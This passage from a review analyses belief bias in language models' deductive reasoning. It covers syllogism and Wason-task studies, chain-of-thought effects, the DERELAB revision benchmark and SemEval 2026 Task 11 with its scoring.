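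The view that models reason with content predicts this order. The view that the strongest models follow form predicts equal accuracy on all four. The third view, that models mix a formal procedure with world knowledge, predicts the same order as the first, since knowledge supports the right answer in the familiar version and conflicts with it in the counterfactual one. The first and third views could still differ on how well a model does with letters. A model with a sound procedure that knowledge only interferes with should do very well there, while a model whose ability depends on familiar material might do badly. Neither view predicts a specific score, so a middling one fits both.

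The order changes if the argument is invalid. "All roses are plants, some flowers are plants, so some flowers are roses" contains only true statements, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The invented model gives the right answer, "invalid", a probability of 56%, compared with 70% when the same argument is written with letters. If ferns replace the flowers, the conclusion becomes false and the probability rises to 92%. A test whose conclusions are all true would therefore show that familiar content helps if the arguments are valid and hurts if they are invalid.

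### Unfamiliar symbols

Abstract wording can also cause difficulties unrelated to belief. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT with the names of family relations replaced by labels such as "r1" and "r2". They had also tried random letters such as "lnqgv", but the models did poorly with them. Replacing people's names with "e1" and "e2" made little difference.

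Replacing words with symbols may not lower accuracy by itself. Tang and colleagues also used puzzles about invented facts, such as which animal likes which, that common knowledge could not help solve. When ChatGPT answered directly, it got 69.0% of the one-step puzzles right in words and 69.1% in symbols. When asked to think step by step, it scored 51.5% in words and 56.2% in symbols on one-step puzzles, and 30.9% and 38.6% on five-step puzzles. Tang and colleagues suggest that odd sentences such as "The squirrel needs the dog" interfered with its reasoning.

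Difficulty also depends on how much the solver has to keep track of. A letter syllogism has three terms, whereas the family problems have about 30 relations. A solver already knows roughly what "aunt" means but has to find the rule that defines "r17". Better models may be able to handle strange symbols, at least in short arguments, since GPT-5 made no mistakes with long random strings in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

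### Comparing all three kinds of problem

The table gives accuracy in per cent where the studies report it, and rank where they don't. All the models in the first three studies date from 2022 or 2023, so those results are mainly of historical interest.

| Study | Model | Agrees with belief | Abstract | Conflicts with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saparov and He, 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Highest | Middle | Lowest, by a little |
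| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | 71.8 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 90.0 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, 2024 (English) | GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 36.6 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, 2024 (English) | GPT-4 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, 2024 (Japanese) | GPT-4 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 60.9 |
| Joishy and colleagues, 2025 | Every model compared | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

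The first study, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), tested an OpenAI model on short chains of categories. In a typical question, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous, and the model must decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. The "true" chains match the real world, the "false" ones join real categories at random, and the "fictional" ones use invented names such as "wumpus". The researchers generated 400 questions for each combination of content, length and sentence order, and checked the model's written proof as well as its answer.

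The model Saparov and He tested did much better with true content. Its accuracy on true content did not fall when the proof grew from three steps to five. With other content, it fell to chance on the hardest five-step problems. They attribute the difference to the model skipping steps it already knew. If so, abstract problems are harder partly because the model has no relevant facts to recall.

The design may have made the true problems even easier. Saparov and He drew them from only three hand-written hierarchies and put eight worked examples before each question. If they drew the hierarchies evenly and independently, the chance that at least one example used the same hierarchy as the question is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. The false and fictional hierarchies were generated randomly, so they would rarely have repeated. Some conclusions in the false hierarchies may also be true by accident, which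 would make conflict with belief look less harmful than it is.

Tang and colleagues' results show recall more clearly. They asked models whether a statement followed from facts and rules about a family, a task where guessing scores 50%. On the familiar version, GPT-4 scored 90.0% with the rules and 90.4% without them, so it could do the task from what it knew about words like "aunt". Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can apply a rule it has just read. GPT-4 scored 67.6% on the symbol version, which does test this ability.

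Tang and colleagues created a version that conflicts with belief by swapping the relation names, so that under one rule any brother who is male is a sister. They conclude that models do worse on this version than on symbols, but on deduction GPT-4 did six points better on it, scoring 73.4%. That difference may not mean much, because ChatGPT's score on the familiar version is 67.1% in one of their tables and 71.8% in another. When GPT-4 had to infer a rule from examples, its scores followed the usual order: 53.6% with familiar words, 21.4% with symbols and 17.8% with the names swapped.

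The next three rows come from *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024), which expanded a Japanese and English collection from 375 problems to 790. The collection was first presented in *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023). The task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither. In English, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did about as well on letters as on believable material, but roughly 15 and 19 points worse, respectively, on unbelievable material. These results suggest that beliefs lower accuracy when they conflict with the correct answer but barely raise it when they agree.

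That conclusion needs qualifying, because the way Ozeki and colleagues label problems could hide some of the help that belief gives. They call a problem "congruent" if all its statements fit common beliefs and "incongruent" if at least one does not, whatever the correct answer is. "Some canines are pets, some pets are smart, so some canines are smart" would count as congruent, although the argument is invalid and belief favours the wrong answer. The congruent group can therefore mix problems where belief favours the right answer with problems where it favours the wrong one.

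The problems in the three groups also differ in logical form. GPT-4 was right on about 89% of the problems where the answer was "follows" or "contradicts", but only 50% of those where the answer was "neither". If the share of "neither" problems were about 38 percentage points higher in the incongruent group than in the congruent one, that alone would produce GPT-4's whole accuracy gap between the two groups in English. A smaller difference would produce part of the gap.

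The human results suggest that the groups differ in difficulty. On a separate multiple-choice test of 80 problems, 440 people scored 49% on problems with letters, 51% on congruent problems and 60% on incongruent ones. People usually do worse when belief conflicts with logic, so the most likely explanation is that the incongruent problems had easier logical forms. GPT-4 scored 85%, 97.5% and 100% on the same groups in Japanese, and 75%, 90% and 80% in English. It scored lowest on letters in both languages, but there were only 20 letter problems, so each one changes the score by five percentage points.

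### A wider test in 2025

The last row of the table comes from *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), which took syllogisms from the dataset of *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) and replaced the nouns with random strings such as "nsjf". Because the forms stay the same, this comparison is cleaner than the one by Ozeki and colleagues. The order of the scores was the same for every model, whether it answered directly, saw worked examples or reasoned step by step. But the models tested by Tang and colleagues had trouble with symbols of this kind, so models might have scored higher with ordinary letters.

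In their main experiment, which had no abstract condition, Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of problems. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. The size of this gap varied widely. On syllogisms the averages were about 96% and 68%, but the two reasoning models scored nearly the same in both cases, with 98.6% and 97.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 89.7% on both for o3-mini. Four of the six sets had no believability labels, so the researchers asked the models which conclusions were true. In two of those four sets, the conflicting problems outnumbered the others by about 15 to 1.

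Joishy and colleagues built the sixth set, CounterLogic, to cover nine rules of inference that deal with whole statements. They report that the models failed on conflicting content under all nine rules, with gaps of over 30 points for disjunctive syllogism (which goes from "p or q" and "not p" to "q") and one other rule that involves negation. Yet the published accuracies average about 76% for agreeing problems and 71% for conflicting ones, a gap of only 4 points. The nine rules have equal numbers of problems, so if two of the gaps are above 30 points, accuracy under the other seven must on average be slightly higher on conflicting problems. Conflict with belief seems to lower accuracy under a few rules, while under the rest the models seem to reason about as well from false statements as from true ones.

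One pair of questions shows belief bias in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The first question has two premises: if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes; and some aircraft are not planes. It asks whether any cars are not vehicles. The logical answer is yes, because the premises together imply that not all cars are vehicles, but the model repeatedly answered no. When "cars" and "vehicles" were swapped, the model answered yes. This is still the logical answer, but it is now also true in the real world, where some vehicles are not cars.

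### The card task with newer models

In the Wason selection task, familiar content usually involves someone obeying or breaking a social rule. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) compared social with non-social rules. Models did better on social rules, but by less than people would, according to the summary in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). Seals and Shalin gave no explicit criterion for what makes a rule social, so Abe and colleagues used a grammatical distinction between deontic rules, which say what someone must or must not do, and descriptive rules, which only state that something is the case.

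They wrote 80 problems of each kind and gave them to nine open models. A model could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted only if it contained exactly the right two. These are the percentages of correct answers without worked examples or instructions to reason. (The first four are reasoning models and write out their reasoning anyway.)

| Model | Descriptive rules | Deontic rules |
|---|---|---|
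| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 21 | 36 |

Every model did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones. Step-by-step instructions did not remove this advantage in the ordinary models. In Llama 3.3 70B, they widened it from 10 points to 39, because accuracy rose on deontic rules and fell on descriptive ones.

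Familiarity does not explain the finding well. Many of the deontic rules are arbitrary, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". Nobody has learned this rule from experience, and it resembles the famous drinking-age puzzle only in its use of "must". The finding is also consistent with tests by Lampinen and colleagues, in which older models succeeded on shuffled rules that required doctors to have parachutes.

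The materials differ in other ways, though. Many descriptive rules require an extra classification step, such as knowing that 7 is prime or that a violin is a musical instrument. The deontic cards often repeat the words of the rule. For the rule that a guard must unlock the door when it is sunny, the cards read "Sunny", "Rainy", "Guard unlocking the door" and "Guard leaving".

The descriptive problems also have a flaw that may explain many of the best model's errors. In the classic task, people know that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, but the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print gives no such information about its cards. Its rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour. The cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green, and the marking scheme accepts only the spiral and green. But the triangle could have a spiral on its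 back, which would break the rule because a triangle is not a primary colour. A solver who takes the wording literally should therefore turn over the triangle too.

GPT-OSS-120B often made this kind of choice. On the 20 descriptive rules without a "not", it added the card that corresponds to the triangle 8 times. Rules with "not" in both halves can create a similar ambiguity for a different card. One such rule is that if a card does not show a musical note, its other side does not have a word for a feeling. The card marked "Fast" does not show a note, so the rule, read literally, forbids a word for a feeling on its back, and the solver needs to turn it over. Both GPT-OSS models did so and were marked wrong. GPT-OSS-120B added such a card on 9 of the 20 rules of this type. These 17 answers make up most of its 24 errors on descriptive rules. On the 20 rules with "not" only in the second half,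 where the literal reading requires no extra card, it added an extra card at most once.

The explanation works less well for Qwen3-14B, which failed to turn over a necessary card on 7 of the 20 rules without a "not". The ambiguity hardly arises with deontic rules, since nobody would expect a card marked "Rainy" to say "Sunny" on the back. So newer models probably handle "must" rules better, but GPT-OSS-120B's 30-point advantage on them may be largely due to how the researchers worded the descriptive problems. Repeating the test with one added sentence about what is on each side of the cards would show how much of the advantage comes from the wording.

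Abe and colleagues also used negation to separate matching bias from a search for confirming cases. Under deontic rules, Llama 3.3 70B showed matching bias: in 62.5% of cases it wrongly turned over the card on which the "then" part is true if the rule mentioned that card, but it never did so if the rule did not mention it. GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3 models never made this error under deontic rules. Lampinen and colleagues found matching bias less often in older models than in people, perhaps partly because of how they scored the answers.

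### Remembering the puzzle

A model may also do well on abstract problems because it has seen them before. Ozeki and colleagues warn that letter syllogisms may be in the training data. "All A are B, all B are C" is a standard textbook example, so a good score on letters does not show that a model can apply the same form to new material. Fresh nonsense words are a better test if the model can read them easily. Joishy and colleagues tried to prevent recognition by having GPT-4o rewrite their formal problems as everyday questions, but acknowledge that this may have introduced inconsistencies.

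With the card task, a model could remember a particular answer, such as "E and 7", or a recipe, such as "turn over the card that fits the first half of the rule and the card that contradicts the second half". This recipe is correct for any if-then rule, so a model that has learned it and applies it correctly is following the rule's logical form. A cruder recipe is to pick the card mentioned in the first half and, for the second half, the card that isn't mentioned. This gives the right answer to the classic puzzle but fails when the second half of the rule contains "not".

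In Abe and colleagues' results, the reasoning models show little sign of using the crude recipe. On descriptive rules with "not" only in the second half, the models chose the card that the recipe would wrongly select at most 10% of the time without worked examples. With "not" in both halves, they chose that card 45% to 60% of the time, but the literal reading also leads to that choice, and they never chose the other wrong card that the recipe would select. However, all these problems were new, and Abe and colleagues leave the effect of exposure to Wason-type problems to later work.

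Wason's original cards could be used to test directly whether a model is recalling the puzzle. A researcher would give the model the original rule, the same rule with new letters and numbers, and the original rule with "not" added to its second half. A much better score on the original than on the new letters and numbers would suggest recall. Adding "not" changes the correct answer from E and 7 to E and 4, so a model that repeats the famous answer will be wrong. Only that wrong answer would be informative, since a model can also reach E and 4 by picking the cards that match the words in the rule.

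## When the bias shrinks and when it returns

The earlier calculation about an invented model also shows when belief should outweigh form. In that calculation, an unbelievable conclusion gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of "invalid". If the model judges form correctly a share *r* of the time and an argument looks valid to it, the form gives odds of *r* to 1 − *r* in favour of "valid". The model therefore answers "valid" only when *r* is above 5/6, or about 83%. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but belief bias should return whenever judging the form becomes hard enough, even in a model that showed no bias on easier problems.

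### Reasoning before answering

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave their ten models the same syllogisms with two kinds of prompt. One asked only for "valid" or "invalid", and the other asked for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two models they discuss most.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
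|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| CE | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

(The last column actually implies a CE of 0.018, and the paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracies for that model and a CE of 0.017. The differences are too small to matter.)

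Reasoning improved accuracy most on problems where belief conflicted with logic. Averaged over all ten models, accuracy rose from 64% to 92% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, and from 80% to 92% on invalid arguments with plausible ones. On belief-consistent problems it rose from 95% to 97.5%. The average CE fell from 0.23 to 0.05.

Steering had made Qwen2.5-32B less biased but less accurate on belief-consistent problems. Written reasoning kept its accuracy on those problems at 99% and raised its accuracy on belief-violating ones from 64% to 90%. Reasoning therefore made the model better at judging logical form and less dependent on plausibility.

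Some bias remained after reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions but none of those with implausible ones. Qwen3-32B's CE did not fall (0.063 before, 0.064 after), although its accuracy rose by five points. The published percentages imply that Qwen3-32B rejected nine of the 87 valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it answered directly and 11 when it reasoned first.

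Existential import, the assumption that the things an argument names exist, may explain some of these rejections. One example in the paper is "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats". A model may notice that nothing is both a cat and a dog, so both premises can be true only if there are no canines, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The matching argument about labradors, dogs and canines gives no reason to doubt that they exist. A model could therefore show a small content effect because it thought carefully about this unstated assumption.

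A model told to reason step by step may still answer straight away. Qwen2.5-7B mostly did this with two other wordings of the step-by-step prompt. Its published averages imply a CE of about 0.27 and an accuracy of about 68% under those wordings, compared with 0.15 and 90% under the wording that worked.

### Reasoning that defends the believable answer

Maraia and colleagues were much more critical of chain of thought, which they compared with their steering method. They report that models often wrote reasoning that justified the believable answer. In one example, the premises are "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion is "no birds are cows". The model called this valid because "a bird is not a mammal".

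That is true, and adding it as a premise would make the argument valid. But the premises establish only that some mammals are not birds, so other mammals could be birds, and some of those birds could be cows. The model added the missing premise from its own knowledge and judged that version of the argument, even though the prompt instructed it to ignore the meaning, realism and plausibility of the statements.

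The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Three models appear in both, and the main score used by Maraia and colleagues, which is accuracy with a penalty for belief bias, can also be calculated from the figures that Bertolazzi and colleagues report.

| Score (%) | Bertolazzi and colleagues, direct | Bertolazzi and colleagues, step by step | Maraia and colleagues, direct | Maraia and colleagues, step by step |
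|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 76 | 51 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 97 | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 94 | 79 | 87 |

Chain of thought helped all three models in both studies. It also helped the other three models that Maraia and colleagues tested in English, and raised the average of all six from 58% to 72%. They rank it last because steering and fine-tuning, which both involve training on syllogisms, reached about 96%.

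Older models account for part of the low average. Mistral 7B rose only from 30% to 34%, and Gemma 2 9B reached only 70%. Neither was in the other study.

The limit on length may explain why Qwen3-14B gained less. Maraia and colleagues asked for an answer within a few sentences and stopped the output at 512 tokens, which a reasoning model like Qwen3-14B can easily exceed. If the text stopped before a clear verdict, the scoring program searched the last 200 characters for "valid" or "invalid" and could pick up a tentative answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked their Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise, but did not ask them to finish within a few sentences.

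Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Gemma 3 12B is a reasoning model. Qwen did better under the tighter limit than in the other study, as this explanation would predict, but Gemma did worse, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different sets of syllogisms. Running the same prompt on the same syllogisms with limits of 512 and 4,096 tokens would show how much of the remaining bias comes from cutting the reasoning short.

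### Decisions with no proof to check

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces biases in everyday judgement. He gave seven models 30 short management decisions covering six biases. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and framing, in which a choice changes when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains.

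Each decision had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the shift in a model's average answer between the two versions, divided by the scale's range. If the average moves from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The score is positive if the answer moved in the direction people's answers typically move, and negative if it moved the other way.

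The reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that did not reason. Their answers shifted by an average of 0.031 more, ignoring direction (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The models that did not reason shifted by roughly 0.25, so even the low end of the interval, a reduction of 0.010, would be a small benefit from reasoning.

Kraishan also set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but the limits did not control how much most of the models wrote. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens they used.

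| | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decline in bias for any of them. For GPT-5.1, the experiment only compares no reasoning with about a paragraph of it, so it doesn't show how several thousand tokens of reasoning would affect a model that normally writes a hundred.

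The score has two weaknesses. First, it ignores direction, so random variation raises it. Kraishan averaged ten answers to each version of a decision. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of a tenth of the scale, a model unaffected by the manipulation will still show an average shift of about 0.036. Some of the extra 0.031 could therefore come from answers that vary more when a model reasons.

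The other weakness concerns the items on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. On these items, models shifted strongly in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that someone who chose the option with the highest expected value would shift the same way. If that is right, the two versions have different best answers, and a perfect reasoner would not score zero.

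The result is clearest for anchoring. All seven models shifted their answers towards the irrelevant number, by 0.163 on average, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced the shift by about 0.015. This reduction appeared on all five anchoring problems but was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

These results are evidence against the general idea that more deliberation makes a model less biased. We can't infer much from them about deductive validity, because a model can check a syllogism. If it keeps thinking about an invalid argument, it may find a possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which proves the argument invalid. Someone who estimates a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number has no comparable test, so further thought may not change the estimate.

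The results also don't fit the view that models have the same biases as people. Of the six biases, only anchoring was reliably in the same direction as in people, and the framing effect was reliably reversed.

### Giving up an earlier answer

*DERELAB* tests a different kind of belief, the answer a model has just given. The benchmark uses rules that hold only in general, such as "objects that are tools are generally made of titanium". The model answers a question about an invented object, then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each. Some facts support its earlier answer and others undermine it.

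The benchmark measures confirmation bias on the turns where the model's previous answer was "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after undermining evidence

The two main kinds of problem are default reasoning, where the rules form a chain from one property to the next, and inheritance reasoning, where narrower categories of object inherit the properties of broader ones unless something blocks the inheritance. These are the results for some of the models.

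| | Default: accuracy after support | Default: accuracy after undermining | Default: gap | Inheritance: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |

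The benchmark covers ten model settings and two kinds of reasoning, which makes 20 combinations. The researchers could not test one of them because GPT-5-mini made no mistakes after supporting evidence. Seventeen of the other 19 results were significant, including Qwen3-32B's gap of 0.008 with thinking on, which is too small to matter.

Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy after undermining evidence by 57 points but lowered its accuracy after supporting evidence by about 10. However, GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had one of the largest gaps on default reasoning.

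The order of the questions also affects the gap. In the benchmark, the model has to give an answer after each new fact about a default rule, then identify the fact's effect on that answer. When the researchers reversed the two questions, Qwen3-32B's gap with thinking off rose from 0.670 to 0.816, and one Gemma model went from no gap to 0.259. They did not repeat this test with thinking on.

A large gap may mean that a model tends to keep its earlier answer, but a model that answered "yes" to everything would also produce one, because it would do well after supporting evidence and badly after undermining evidence. Turns where the model had answered "no" and the new evidence supported "yes" could separate the two explanations. A model that tends to keep its answers would stay with "no", while one that favours "yes" would switch. The confirmation-bias analysis leaves those turns out.

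Scoring may also be a problem in tests of default reasoning. Suppose that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium things are generally heavy. A model concludes that a tool is heavy, and is then told that the tool is not titanium. The tool could still be heavy for another reason, so "unknown" seems the best answer, but *DERELAB* describes the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no".

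GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the expected new answer only 20% of the time. *DERELAB* interprets this as the model recognising that its answer has weakened and still saying "yes". But when the correct answer changed between the first and last turns of a conversation, GPT-5-mini wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time, so it may often have moved from "yes" to "unknown".

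On inheritance problems, the undermining fact is about the property being asked about, so "no" is clearly right, and GPT-5-mini's gap almost disappeared. Counting how many wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown" would test this explanation. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.1, which wrongly kept its first answer in 43% of the default conversations where the correct answer changed.

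Whatever the explanation, this is not belief bias as defined for syllogisms, because the objects in the main tests have invented names and the models have no prior beliefs about them. The results do show that a model can have trouble revising an answer even when world knowledge doesn't favor that answer.

### Longer arguments

The calculation at the start of this section implies a specific effect of argument length. Suppose that a model gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time, and that one wrong step makes it misjudge the whole argument. It will judge a three-step argument correctly 86% of the time and a four-step argument 81% of the time. With the cut-off at 83%, the model should accept a valid three-step argument for an unbelievable conclusion but reject a valid four-step one.

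The opposite error, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, should take more steps to appear. In the same calculation, a believable conclusion is weaker evidence than an unbelievable one, favouring "valid" by only 1.8 to 1. It outweighs the argument's form when the model's accuracy falls below 64%, which takes nine steps. A test that stopped at five steps could show that a model wrongly rejects unbelievable conclusions but miss its tendency to accept believable ones.

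Testing this requires varying length and content together, as Saparov and He did in 2022. Their model did worse on longer proofs only when the content was false or fictional. This fits the prediction, but the design may have made the problems with true content easier. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* also includes both conclusions that violate world knowledge and syllogisms with more than two premises.

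*DERELAB* provides newer evidence on the effect of length alone. In its larger hierarchies, the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer as the new fact moved further from the object in question. The probability fell with distance for five of the nine model settings in this analysis. It dropped by about six percentage points per extra step for Gemma 4 31B and about seven for Llama 3.1 8B. It did not decline for GPT-5.1.

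Because the names are invented, these declines are not content effects. They show that the models become less sure of the correct answer as the chain grows, which is when belief should begin to matter. To test this, a researcher would need to write each argument in all four combinations of validity and plausibility at each length. If accuracy fell equally for all four, length would have made the problems harder without making the models more biased.

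### Specialist subjects

The distinction between difficulty and bias also applies when the subject changes. *SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tests models on biomedical arguments. It uses existing biomedical databases to fill 28 argument schemes with human genome pathways (groups of genes that work together). The models' task is to identify valid conclusions and pick out the premises that support them.

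A low score on such a test could have several causes. Suppose a model gets 95% of everyday syllogisms right and 80% of biomedical ones. It might score 80% on all four combinations of validity and plausibility, for a CE of zero. Or it might score 100% when biology supports the correct answer and 60% when biology conflicts with it, for a CE of 0.40. The overall accuracy is the same, but in the first case the model has difficulty with the terms or sentences, and in the second its knowledge of biology biases its answers.

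Matched variants, which keep the logical form and change the content, can separate these cases. Each biomedical argument would need a version with a false conclusion and a version in invented words of similar length. The researcher would also have to test what the model has learned about the subject. If it has never learned whether a gene belongs to a pathway, a statement about the two is close to a statement in invented words, and there is no prior belief to bias the answer. Obscure subjects might therefore lower accuracy while reducing belief bias. The bias should be strongest where a model has learned the facts well but has difficulty with the argument's logic.

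*DERELAB* includes a small test that keeps the rules and the order of the facts the same but replaces invented names with real ones such as "mandolin". This made little consistent difference on default reasoning, but on branching hierarchies all seven models tested did better with real names, by 11 points on average. Gemma 4 12B went from 66% to 90%.

*DERELAB* treats these gains as insignificant, but seven gains out of seven are hard to attribute to chance, even though the models all answered the same questions. Real names may make it easier to track which branch an object is on, which would be a content effect without belief bias.

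Legal and political arguments raise a further difficulty because people disagree about which conclusions are plausible. A researcher can't label a conclusion about rent control true or false in the way that Bertolazzi and colleagues labelled statements about labradors. One solution is to ask the model which conclusions it accepts, as Joishy and colleagues did. The researcher can then check whether, among arguments of the same form, the model more often judges valid the ones whose conclusions it accepts.

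Legal arguments also tend to leave premises unstated, and a good reader supplies them. The model that added "a bird is not a mammal" made a mistake because the task was to judge the argument as written, but adding an obvious missing premise may be the correct way to read a lawyer's brief. Researchers testing models on legal arguments would therefore have to specify which premises a model may add before they could count an addition as an error.

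## Removing the content before the argument is judged

One possible remedy for belief bias is to remove the subject matter before the argument is judged. A language model translates the argument into its logical form, and a separate program that receives only the form checks whether it is valid. Steering is meant to do something similar inside the model, but this method produces a written form that a person can check.

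### From English to a verdict

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) discusses a valid syllogism with an implausible conclusion: some fish are penguins, all penguins are birds, so some birds are fish. With letters for the three terms, it becomes "Some X are Y. All Y are Z. So some Z are X."

Logicians label the four types of statement A ("all"), E ("no"), I ("some") and O ("some are not"). To name an argument's form, they list the premise that contains the last term of the conclusion, then the other premise, then the conclusion. Here the last term is X, so the order is "some X are Y" (I), "all Y are Z" (A) and "some Z are X" (I), which gives IAI. They also number the form from 1 to 4, called its figure, according to where the term shared by the premises appears. Here the shared term is Y, which comes last in the first of these premises and first in the second,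 so the argument is in figure 4.

The argument can then be judged by looking up its form in a list of valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) lists the 24 forms that are valid if every category has at least one member.

| Figure | Place of the shared term in the two premises | Valid forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First, last | AAA, EAE, AII, EIO, AAI, EAO |
| 2 | Last, last | EAE, AEE, EIO, AOO, EAO, AEO |
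| 3 | First, first | AAI, IAI, AII, EAO, OAO, EIO |
| 4 | Last, first | AAI, AEE, IAI, EAO, EIO, AEO |

IAI is in the row for figure 4, so the argument is valid.

A theorem prover reaches the same verdict without a table. It takes formulas in first-order logic, the standard formal language for "all", "some", "not" and "if". The premises become

∃x (Fish(x) ∧ Penguin(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))

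and the program adds the denial of the conclusion, ¬∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Fish(x)). By the first formula, something is both a fish and a penguin. By the second, that thing is also a bird. It is therefore a bird and a fish, which the denial rules out. The premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid. If the three formulas had been consistent, it would have been invalid.

Provers normally follow modern logic, so a programmer has to add statements such as "there are penguins" to get the same answers as the table.

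### A competition on syllogisms

Most of the evidence on this remedy comes from one competition, Task 11 of SemEval 2026, which involved judging whether syllogisms are valid regardless of their plausibility. SemEval is an annual series of shared tasks in language technology. The organisers released 960 English syllogisms for training: 240 valid and plausible, 240 valid and implausible, 234 invalid and plausible, and 246 invalid and implausible. Many have elaborate wording, such as "every canine falls under the category of mammals" in an invalid example with a true conclusion.

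In subtask 1, systems judged new English syllogisms, and in subtask 2 they also had to filter out irrelevant premises. Subtasks 3 and 4 repeated these tasks in 12 languages, including Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, although the training set was only in English.

The organisers measured bias with what they call the total content effect (TCE). Like the score in the steering study by Valentino and colleagues, it also counts response bias, so it is not comparable with the CE. If VP is the accuracy on valid, plausible arguments in per cent, and VI, IP and II are the accuracies on the other three groups, then

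TCE = ¼ × (|VP − VI| + |IP − II| + |VP − IP| + |VI − II|)

The first two gaps compare plausible with implausible arguments, and the last two compare valid with invalid ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo's results show an extreme case of response bias. When they let a theorem prover decide everything, it was right on 50.5% of the plausible valid arguments and 53.9% of the implausible valid ones, but on 98.0% of the plausible invalid arguments and 97.2% of the implausible invalid ones. The TCE was 26.3, while the CE would be −0.02.

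The ranking score divides accuracy by a penalty:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + TCE))

Most of the penalty falls on the first few points of TCE. These are the scores of a system with 95% accuracy.

| TCE (percentage points) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 56 | 40 | 28 | 21 |

The score depends heavily on the unit used for TCE. If the organisers had entered a TCE of 3 points as 0.03, the same system would have scored 92 instead of 40.

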